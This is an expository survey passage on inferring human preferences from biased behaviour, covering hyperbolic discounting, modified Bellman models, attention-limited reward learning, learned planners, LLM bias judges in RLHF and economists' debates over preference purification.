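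Economists divide people who discount hyperbolically into two types, naive and sophisticated. A naive person assumes that she will weigh rewards later as she does now. Three steps away from the rewards of 6 and 10, she plans to take the 10, but when she arrives she takes the 6. A sophisticated person knows that she will take the 6 if she passes it, so she looks for a route that avoids it.

The streets contain a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Every restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting from close by and still be worth less overall. In one episode, the walker takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the farther donut branch when she passes it. A rational walker who preferred the café would have kept walking, and one who preferred donuts would have gone to the branch closer to her starting point.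 The learner infers that she is either extremely erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for it, but only moderately more, because she didn't walk past the donut shop.

In another episode, the walker takes a long detour to the café that avoids the tempting branch, as a sophisticated person would. If the noodle shop on that detour is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. Her route alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the learner keeps both.

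### Checking the learner against human judges

The walker is fictional, so nobody can ask her what she wanted. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same routes, because they assumed that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the donut route or the detour, after two episodes in which the walker went to the café. The participants knew that she had accurate information. Evans and colleagues had them rate four explanations from 1 to 3. For the donut route, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the café was too far. Participants rated temptation highest for the donut route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

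The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and the guarantee of accurate information. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for the donut route and 40 for the detour. They now cited temptation less often than false beliefs or plain preferences, and the learner also rated these three kinds of explanation as the most likely. It rated temptation lower because temptation produces these routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

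The third experiment is the most directly relevant to value learning. Fifty people saw three episodes in which the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. A learner without discounting infers that she prefers donuts. The learner with discounting gave a probability of 59% that she prefers the café, and 54% of the people also thought she preferred it.

This is weaker support than it may seem. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points on the 54%, so the range includes an even split, and if each of the 50 people gave one answer, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The people were divided and the learner was unsure, which still counts against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most often, since that rule predicts a clear majority for donuts. But matching human judges doesn't make the learner accurate. If people are too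 quick to see temptation in others, a learner that matches them will be too, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Evans and colleagues studied two ways of going wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wanted to cover many more and to measure how much each one matters to a learner. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational agent evaluates its situation:

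V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a situation s is the value of the best action a available there. An action may lead to several new situations s′, with probabilities P. For each one, the agent multiplies the new situation's value by a discount factor γ, just below 1, and adds the reward r collected on the way there. The action's value is the average of these sums, weighted by P. A computer solves the equation by starting with rough values and updating them repeatedly until they settle. To simulate a biased person, Chan and colleagues changed one part of the equation and solved it in the same way.

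| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | A weighted average that favours better actions | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann rule |
| The probabilities P | Likely outcomes become more likely still, or all outcomes become more equal | Too much or too little sense of control |
| The probabilities P | Good outcomes become more likely, or bad ones do | Optimism or pessimism |
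| The reward r | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses get a different weight from gains | Insensitivity to scale and, when losses weigh more, loss aversion |
| The sum of rewards | The highest single reward counts in place of the total | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| The discount factor γ | A lower γ, a fixed number of steps beyond which nothing counts, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

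Chan and colleagues first used 20 small random environments with ten situations and two actions each. They drew a reward function from a set of 64, let a simulated person act on it for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and calculated exactly what a Bayesian learner should believe afterwards. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative log of the probability it gives to the true reward function, so lower is better.

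When the learner had the right model of the person and enough data, it did better with some irrational people than with a rational one. This was true for at least one setting of every change in the table except the change to the reward. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps, a strongly optimistic person was the most informative. The results were similar in a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect.

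A driving simulation shows why. The driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up her speed. She has one of four reward functions, which differ only in how much she minds missing her target speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars under all four, so the learner finds out almost nothing about which one she has. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she merges unless she cares enough about speed, in which case she tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road. The learner began with a 25% probability on each reward function. Its probabilities barely changed after it watched the far-sighted driver, but after it watched the driver who planned three steps ahead, its typical probability on the true function rose to about 50%.

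Rational people with different preferences often do the same thing, because the same action is best for all of them. Chan and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, a choice between an action worth 0 and an action worth an unknown whole number of 1 or more. A rational person always takes the second action, so an observer learns nothing about the number from her choices. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so an observer can infer the number from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

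### When the learner has the wrong model

All of this assumes that the learner knows the person's bias. Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the usual default, a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 10, on people who had other biases. The learner often did worse than if it had skipped the inference and kept its starting probabilities.

In the grid, for example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom because the one at the top is beyond her horizon. The learner assumes that she considered both, and concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one. Mistakes like this can leave the learner further from the truth than it started. If it spreads its probability evenly over four reward functions, its log loss is 1.4, but if it shifts its probability to a wrong one and leaves only 1% for the true one, its loss is 4.6. The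 short-sighted driver would mislead it too, because a far-sighted driver would merge under all four reward functions. When this driver leaves the road instead, the learner has to treat the manoeuvre as an accident or infer that she likes it.

The model of the bias doesn't need to be perfect, however. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when a learner confuses two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon, and found that each was a much better model of the other than the Boltzmann rule was. Learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still required a precise model.

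These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants to write biases into the model, since nobody will ever measure a person's discount rate exactly. But the conditions were favourable. Each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have many. The comparison was also with a Boltzmann model with a fixed β, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to the person removes some of the error. Theorists have also constructed cases in which a tiny error in the model of the human produces a very large error in the inferred reward.

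Chan and colleagues say they simulated people because testing a learner on real people requires knowing their true reward functions, which an experimenter would have to infer from behaviour or from what people say. If the experimenter is wrong about which biases affect that evidence, learners that make the same mistake will score better on the test. A simulation avoids this problem, but it can only show how much a learner gains from knowing about a bias that a person has, not which biases people have.

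### Attention and beliefs

More recent work has extended the list to what people notice and what they believe about the machines they are judging.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who can't attend to everything on the road. She picks a few objects to think about, weighing how useful each would be for her plan against the effort of keeping it in mind, and then plans as though nothing else existed. Habit also affects her choice, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice. The learning system has to estimate these tendencies from how she drives.

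With 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid, the method estimated their tendencies to notice or ignore ice and traffic cones well, but did worse with parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even a driver who tends to ignore them usually notices them, so the tendency rarely affects what she does. In simulated traffic built from recordings of real roads, the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate a driver's tendencies.

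Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by giving her odd preferences. They let the algorithm assign a positive reward to driving on ice and adjust her noise level and discount factor, but it still couldn't reproduce her behaviour. She drove over two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly visited one of them and sometimes failed to reach her destination. So a learner can sometimes detect that it is missing a bias, because no reward function available to it fits. This doesn't contradict the theorem that every reward function fits any behaviour, because the theorem applies when the planner can vary, and Banerjee and colleagues held it fixed. Their own method takes the driver's reward function as known and infers only her biases. They leave inferring both together, and testing on human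 drivers, to future work.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider false beliefs. Suppose a person compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. If she believes the car drives perfectly, she should prefer the cliff road. But if the car is still slightly clumsy after training, following her preference could make it drive off the cliff. The standard model of feedback assumes she judges only what happens in the clips. A later alternative assumes she judges each action by how well a perfect driver could do from there, and Dandekar and colleagues replace that perfect driver with the driver she imagines. In an experiment, they found that changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities also changed those people's preferences. A learner that ignores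 such beliefs could conclude that she likes cliffs, or that she doesn't mind long journeys.

Attention matters for language models too, because raters often compare long answers in a hurry. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes the formula

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are those the rater would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention is the share of the difference in value that she notices, and the default covers anything that draws her to an answer regardless of its value, such as its position or format. If A is better by 4 but attention is only 0.05, she picks A 55% of the time, the same rate as if A were better by 0.2 and attention were 1. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the difference is hidden and the second hard because the answers are close. The Boltzmann rule treats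 the answers as close in value in both cases, which is dangerous if the hidden difference is a subtle error in a fluent answer.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose that three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. C is obviously worse than B, so people choose B over C 88% of the time. A's merits are harder to see, so people choose A over either B or C only 60% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, a reward model based on the Boltzmann rule scores C at 0, A at about 1.0 and B at about 1.1. B's large margin over C lifts it above A, although most people prefer A to B, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct the error.

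Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) should add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the share of the data that breaks this rule was 4.2%. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. So no single scale of quality fits these votes exactly. Xing acknowledges that attention may not be the cause, because the votes mix many people and many kinds of question, and that mixing can break the rule by itself. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side.

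Adding attention to the model also creates a problem, because Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. If each pair of answers can have its own default, any set of values fits the votes, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem inside a model designed to avoid it. Data other than votes, such as response times, can help. In an older experiment on perception, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed almost nothing about how large the difference was, but their response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A company that recorded how long its raters took might be able to distinguish some pairs of answers with hidden differences from pairs that are nearly equal.

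### Who decides what goes on the list

A list of biases is never complete. Chan and colleagues say that people have some "yet to be discovered", and every learner in this section had a list that its designers fixed in advance. When somebody errs in a way that isn't on the list, the learner has to attribute the error to noise, to preferences or to a bias that is on the list. If a man plans to go to the gym but stays at home because his knee hurts, a learner that models temptation but not pain would classify him as a procrastinator, and an assistant that relied on it might start nagging him.

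Defenders can answer that the Boltzmann rule is also a list, with one entry, and that an approximate model of the right bias usually beats it. This is a good reason to add the biases that psychologists understand best, since a learner with a short list will read other biases as preferences. It is a weaker reason to keep adding more, because every new entry gives the learner another way to explain the same behaviour, and with a long list it can infer little about preferences. Evans and colleagues found several explanations for a single walk to lunch with only two biases. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Skalse and Abate, studies how a person's behaviour only partly determines her reward function even when the learner knows that she discounts in some non-exponential way.

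The other objection is that calling something a bias is already a judgement. In the learner that Evans and colleagues built, discounting belongs to the planner, and the undiscounted values are the person's preferences. We could instead move the discounting into the reward function and say that she cares less about things that are further away, and the predictions would be identical. Treating discounting as a bias therefore puts what she wants when planning lunch from a distance ahead of what she wants outside the donut shop, and her behaviour doesn't show that this is right. Evans conceded some of this to Davey, saying that one result of the research was "realizing that this is very difficult".

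Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) argue in *Why wait?* that hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to the risk that a delayed reward never arrives. Suppose a promised reward might vanish at any moment, at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. If her uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 per step, the chance that the reward survives a given delay is 1/(1 + delay), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula. Steep discounting is more common among poorer people, and Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that this can also be a reasonable response to their circumstances. An assistant that treated steep discounting as a bias would overrule people whose caution made sense.

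Risk doesn't justify all of this behavior, though. A person who reasoned in this way would conclude after three uneventful steps that the danger was probably low. She would then give the 10 an 80% chance of lasting one more step, making it worth 8, and would stick to her plan instead of taking the 6. The reversal is therefore better evidence of a mistake than the discounting curve is, unless she has learned something else along the way. Tannira and Bettencourt also note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than experimenters observe.

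Some entries on the list require more judgement than others. Hardly anyone would say that the walker valued arriving at a closed noodle shop, and she would probably say she didn't as soon as she saw the sign. But people disagree about whether someone who stops for a donut has made a mistake. Programmers who write the discount rate into the planner take a side in that disagreement, but they do so in a line of code that others can find, question and change.

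## The view that biases can be learned or detected from data

A programmer has to know about a bias, such as giving in to temptation, before writing it into the planner, and no list of biases is complete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might wrongly infer that the student enjoys the late nights before the deadline. An assistant that relied on this inference could delete the draft to give the student more late nights of writing.

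Supporters of a third approach want the learner to find the biases itself. Programs that learned from examples replaced hand-written rules for spotting cats, and perhaps they can also replace hand-written rules for spotting mistakes.

### A neural network in place of the planner

Shah and colleagues model the human's planner with a neural network that takes a map of an environment and a reward function, and returns the probability of each action in each situation. They use a value iteration network, whose layers approximate the repeated updates used to solve the Bellman equation. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, which determine how it plans. It can turn a competent planner into one that plans only a few steps ahead, for example, without anyone having to specify that bias.

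Training adjusts the weights of the network that represents the planner in small steps, so that its predictions gradually fit the observed behaviour better. The same procedure can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the reward function. A learner that knows either the rewards or the planner can therefore infer the other. If it knows neither, behaviour alone can't determine both, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour.

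To narrow the choice, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out a planner with a separate rule for every map, but a planner that always picks the worst action still fits every map if the reward function is negated. When they trained the network and the rewards together on this assumption alone, a system that maximised the inferred rewards collected only 2.6% of the true reward available, about as much as it would with a reward function picked at random.

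They therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions. The first was that the person's rewards are already known for some tasks. They trained the network on 7,000 such tasks, froze its weights, and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

The other assumption was that the person is close to rational. They simulated perfectly rational people in 7,000 tasks, trained the network to imitate them, and used it to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 records of biased behaviour. Then they adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit those records better. Only the starting point keeps the network near rationality, so the strength of the assumption depends on details such as how long training lasts. When Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, raised this in 2020, Shah agreed that a penalty for straying from rational planning would probably have been better.

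The experiments used simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids and sometimes slipped sideways. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties. Five of the people each had a different bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, overconfidence that a step would go as intended, underconfidence about this, or short-sightedness. A sixth was rational. Each of the six also had a version that made random (Boltzmann) errors. To score a learner, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal plan for the rewards it had inferred and measured what share of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

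| Learner | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near rationality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

### Where the gains came from

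Both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the table suggests that this was mostly because they coped with random errors. Among people who made no such errors, assuming perfect rationality worked as well as learning the planner. Among people who did make them, the method that started near rationality scored only one point higher than the Boltzmann assumption, while the method that used known rewards scored nearly eight points higher. That larger gain came entirely from the two hyperbolic discounters, for whom the score rose from about 76% to over 98%. The averages for the other four were the same.

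The test was also lenient. Shah told Filan that the score depended mainly on whether the learner found the square with the highest reward. An overconfident person who takes a dangerous route to that square still shows the learner where it is. A bias that leads someone to the wrong destination, as temptation does in the crisps aisle, should mislead the learner more.

Using a neural network to plan reduced performance. For a rational person without random errors, an exact planner recovered rewards that earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the learned planners managed about 87%. Although the exact planner made no allowance for bias, it also beat both learned planners for all five biased people who made no random errors. But its score fell below 10% for two of those who did. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from imprecise planning,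 though they expected better networks to reduce that loss.

Even with better networks, researchers would still have to supply the assumptions. To use known rewards with real people, a researcher needs tasks in which it is clear what people want. Filan suggested borrowing a method from economics, in which experimenters pay participants in lottery tickets. Under expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability, two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one to a person who wants the prize. Real people often depart from this theory, and a researcher who trains the planner this way has decided in advance that those departures are biases.

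A planner learned from choices about lottery tickets may also reveal little about how people choose crisps, because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. People also change, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality treats their policy as fixed. If the woman learns after a year to stay away from the shelf, the network's model of her will be out of date.

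*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) loosens the assumption of a single, constant planner. A robot watches some demonstrations, then asks for more that focus on what it has not understood. The method keeps one reward function throughout, but gives the person a separate β for each feature of the task and lets these values differ between the first demonstrations and the later ones. For example, someone who paid no attention to a fragile vase at first may handle it carefully once the robot has asked about it. However, the researchers set the high and low values of β using simulated human feedback, so they still had to decide how an inattentive person behaves.

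By 2020, Shah had become less enthusiastic about the approach. In the interview with Filan, Shah mostly agreed that the Boltzmann rule is a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and ranks better actions above worse ones. But Shah still expected that a system using it would mistake systematic errors for preferences, and was "not at all convinced" that the 2019 paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. In Shah's view, a good assistant would learn what people want mainly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and would get much less than a fifth of its information by inferring goals from their behaviour.

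### Asking a language model which choices look biased

A system trained on psychology texts has already seen descriptions of biases such as the planning fallacy, so it doesn't need to infer them from behavior in a gridworld. Horter and colleagues use a language model to judge the comparisons that people make in RLHF. One of their examples is the well-known Linda problem. People are told that Linda studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests, and are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

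In their method, the judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula then sets β for that comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40 on the larger of their two datasets. With these values, β is 0.998 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.002 for a choice with D = 0.6. Since β multiplies the reward difference in the Boltzmann rule, the second choice has almost no effect on the reward model.

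D describes the answer the rater chose, not how tempting the question was. A rater who knows some statistics and gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps her full influence. This is sensible because correct answers to tricky questions are especially informative. On the smaller dataset, weights based only on the question led to 9.4% correct answers, about the same as a fixed β, while weights based only on the chosen answer led to 54.6%.

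The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and its makers worked with a psychologist. The larger comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), who generated 30,000 tests of 30 biases in management decisions. Malberg and colleagues asked others not to train models on the tests, but Horter and colleagues got permission to do so. Horter and colleagues removed the tests for stereotyping, which left 29,000. They reduced each question to two answers, one counted as correct and one showing the bias.

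Horter and colleagues wrote the ratings for these pairs themselves to imitate biased raters, instead of collecting them from people. They usually included three comparisons favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They fitted a reward model to the ratings and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the larger dataset's test questions correctly.

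| Biased ratings per correct rating | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The figure was only 1.8%, even though a quarter of the ratings were correct, because reinforcement learning trains the language model to give whichever answer scores higher. With β = 1, the reward model fits a three-to-one majority by scoring the biased answer about 1.1 higher, so the language model gives that answer almost every time. A different fixed β changes the size of the gap but not its direction, and values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better.

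On BRU, with the same three-to-one ratings, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions, that gain could be due to chance. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on the larger dataset. Training Mistral-7B with the method did not significantly change its score on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

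### How much of this is the judge

For the correct answer to win against three biased ratings, its single rating needs more than three times the weight of each of the others. With k = 30, a small difference in the judge's probabilities is enough. If the judge gives the majority answer a 52% chance of being the biased one and the correct answer a 48% chance, the formula gives their ratings weights of 0.027 and 0.083, which is just enough to overturn the majority.

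In the row with equal numbers of ratings, each question has one rating in each direction, so the ratings contain no information about which answer is better. The trained model still got 82.7% right, close to the judge's own 82.2% accuracy at picking out the biased answer. The language model had evidently learned the judge's opinions. In the other rows, the ratings conflicted with those opinions, and accuracy fell.

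Results for individual biases fit this explanation. The judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 of the 29 biases, and on all of these the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. The judge was less than 55% accurate on four biases, where the method added at most one point. A nearly random judge did not lower the share of correct answers, which Horter and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but a fixed β gave only 1.8% correct answers on average, so the share could hardly have fallen.

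The judge for the larger dataset was another small Mistral model, which scored some biases backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct from biased answers on a set of questions with known answers. This requires much less labelling than marking every comparison, and it supports Armstrong's hope that a few labelled examples might be enough. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which picked out the biased answer 98% of the time with no such correction. It had presumably learned the textbook standard from its training data.

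So the method takes its standard for what counts as a bias from an answer key, or from texts the judge has read, rather than discovering it. It then applies that standard to ratings nobody has checked. This is useful in the Linda problem, because the standard there is elementary probability and hardly any rater would defend the mistake after seeing it explained.

### When the answer key is debatable

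Other questions in the larger dataset have less secure answers. To test for loss aversion, Malberg and colleagues offer a choice between a sure gain, such as £100, and a coin toss that either wins more than twice that amount or loses £100. They count consistently taking the sure gain as bias. They state that the gamble pays more on average, but this is true only if the prize is above £300. With a prize of £250, the gamble is worth £75 on average, so a person who takes the £100 still counts as biased despite doing better on average and running no risk. With a prize of £320, the gamble is worth £110, and many careful people would give up £10 on average to avoid an even chance of losing £100.

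Malberg and colleagues' test for risk compensation marks a manager as biased if a new safety rule makes her more willing to take a risk. They mention an economist's argument that this is rational, which is plausible because the risk has become smaller. Their test for in-group bias counts rewarding a member of one's own group instead of an outsider as a bias, though some people would call it loyalty.

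Horter and colleagues acknowledge a danger of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where decades of experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good reply for the Linda problem. For the coin toss, however, the experiments show only that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The claim that they shouldn't is a further judgment that someone has to add.

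If nobody has written an answer key, the judge has to make that decision. Suppose raters compare advice to pay £20 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £1,000 with advice to keep the £20. The average loss without insurance is £10, so the policy costs twice what it pays back on average. Three in four raters still prefer to insure, because losing £1,000 once would hurt them far more than losing £10 a hundred times.

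A judge that equates rationality with the highest average payoff might give the majority's cautious choice a D of 0.6. Their β would then be 0.002, and the quarter who would rather keep the £20 would determine what the language model learns to recommend. The calculation is the same as for Linda, but here it discards the considered preference of a majority. A judge that regards caution as reasonable would leave their ratings unchanged. Collecting more ratings would not show which judge is right. Nor would 20 labelled examples, because the labeller must first decide whether this kind of caution is a mistake.

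### How well language models judge people

The best evidence on how language models predict people's choices comes from *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The study had several models predict what a participant would pick in nearly 10,000 choices between gambles that large numbers of people had already made. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that paid more on average, while people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that option. GPT-4o predicted the real choices only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

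Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 observations of someone choosing between sets of objects and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers. But psychologists have found that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a model that agrees with human observers can share their error.

A judge that overestimates people's rationality could mistake a bias for a preference by assuming that the woman has good reasons for her nightly crisps. If a developer has told it to look for biases, it could instead flag every choice that doesn't maximise the average payoff as a bias, including the insurance. Liu and colleagues didn't ask their models to flag biases, so their results don't show which mistake is more likely.

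The error also varies too much for a developer to correct it with a simple adjustment. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's real choices in lottery games with the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini made when simulating those players. Both models were more cautious than the people, and their choices were further from the players' in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the players' everyday language. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than humans, and their answers showed far more concern about moral and health risks than people's do.

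Most of these models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at noticing plain mistakes. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, large advanced models often gave rational answers. On questions about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people. The models were answering for themselves, not judging others, but the pattern suggests that progress will help more with beliefs, as in the Linda problem, than with preferences, as in choices about insurance. A judge with human-like attitudes to risk might not treat the cautious raters as biased, but it could also overlook a bias that it shares with them.

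A developer could restrict the judge to errors of logic and fact, and accept people's attitudes to risk, delay and loyalty as they are. That would protect the raters who want insurance. It would also prevent the judge from treating the woman's purchase of crisps as a mistake, because she makes no error of logic or fact. She knows what is in the bag and that she will probably regret buying it.

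## The view that no bias-free preference lies underneath

Anyone who calls the woman's nightly purchase a mistake needs a standard other than logic and fact. The usual standard is the real preference that temptation keeps her from acting on. Sceptics doubt that she has one. They think people often form a preference at the moment of choice, from whatever they notice and feel then. On this view, an observer who sorts the result into wants and mistakes is imposing that distinction.

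This view goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which limits what a learner can infer from a person's behaviour but is consistent with there being a fact about what she wants. If the sceptics are right, even a complete record of her thoughts might not determine what she wants.

### Three chocolate sales

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three ways of selling chocolates. In the first, the anchoring experiment, the last digits of buyers' social security numbers influence the price they would pay. In the second, one seller is polite and the other very rude, and Armstrong is confident that buyers would pay the rude seller less. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other disgusting.

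One detail changes in each sale, and the price changes with it. Yet Armstrong expects almost everyone to call the effect of the digits a bias, and almost nobody to say the same about taste. People would disagree about the rude seller, because manners don't change the chocolate but many of us think it reasonable to take them into account.

Armstrong finds the wide agreement about easy cases encouraging. A sceptic can accept that agreement but explain it differently, because the manners sale suggests that nothing about the buyer determines where bias ends and preference begins. Two observers could know everything about her irritation and how it affected her offer, and still disagree about whether it distorted her preference or was part of it.

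Even in the number sale, a value learner can identify the bias without learning what the buyer would pay without the number's influence. Suppose she offers $12 after thinking of a low number and $20 after thinking of a high one. We can agree that the number shouldn't matter, but removing it leaves other influences, such as the price on the next shelf or what she paid last time. She may have no underlying price that is independent of them.

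### Welfare without a true utility function

Economists have argued about this for decades because they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on observable choices instead of utility, an inner quantity that nobody could measure. If a shopper takes x when she could have had y, she reveals a preference for x over y. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so she must not take y on another day when she could have had x. As long as she meets this condition, her preferences are a summary of her choices, and no bias can separate the two.

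*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

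Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge people's welfare without answering that question. They separate the objects a person chooses between from ancillary conditions, features of the situation that affect the choice but that an adviser should ignore, such as a number the person has just heard. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. For someone who values the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, the mug is better than $2 and worse than $10, but it can't be ranked against $5.

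This rule cannot give an adviser a circular ranking. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. If the person were offered all three, the presence of a would rule out choosing b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a. But she has to choose one of them, so such a ranking is impossible.

However, the rule often fails to rank the options. If the woman leaves crisps off her morning order and buys them in the evening, it doesn't rank an evening with crisps above or below one without. Bernheim and Rangel observe that some people would trust the earlier choice, because she makes it away from temptation, and others would trust the later one, because she fully appreciates the reward only then. They conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". An analyst can get more rankings by excluding choices that people make when confused or manipulated, but must first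 decide which choices those are.

Analysts also have to separate the objects being chosen from the conditions under which the choice is made. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that another person takes over the decision. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so its colour is part of the object, whereas the moment at which the owner would have chosen is a condition. The seller's rudeness could be either, depending on what the buyer minds. If she dislikes dealing with him, it is a condition, because a friend could buy the chocolates for her and she would avoid it. If she dislikes her money going to a rude man, it is part of the object, because her friend's purchase would still pay him. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about how to make this distinction.

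The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin keep the idea of a true preference and look for choices that reveal a mistake. According to Infante and colleagues, Kőszegi and Rabin infer a person's beliefs from her bets by assuming that she prefers more money and a better chance of winning. Suppose she has seen a fair coin land heads three times, and now prefers a ticket that pays £10 on tails to one that pays £11 on heads. She must wrongly think tails is more likely, and if she knew the odds were even, she would take the £11 ticket.

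The reasoning is sound if she has no intrinsic preference for heads or tails, which hardly anyone would question. But the method corrects beliefs, and the woman buying crisps has no false belief to correct.

### The inner rational agent

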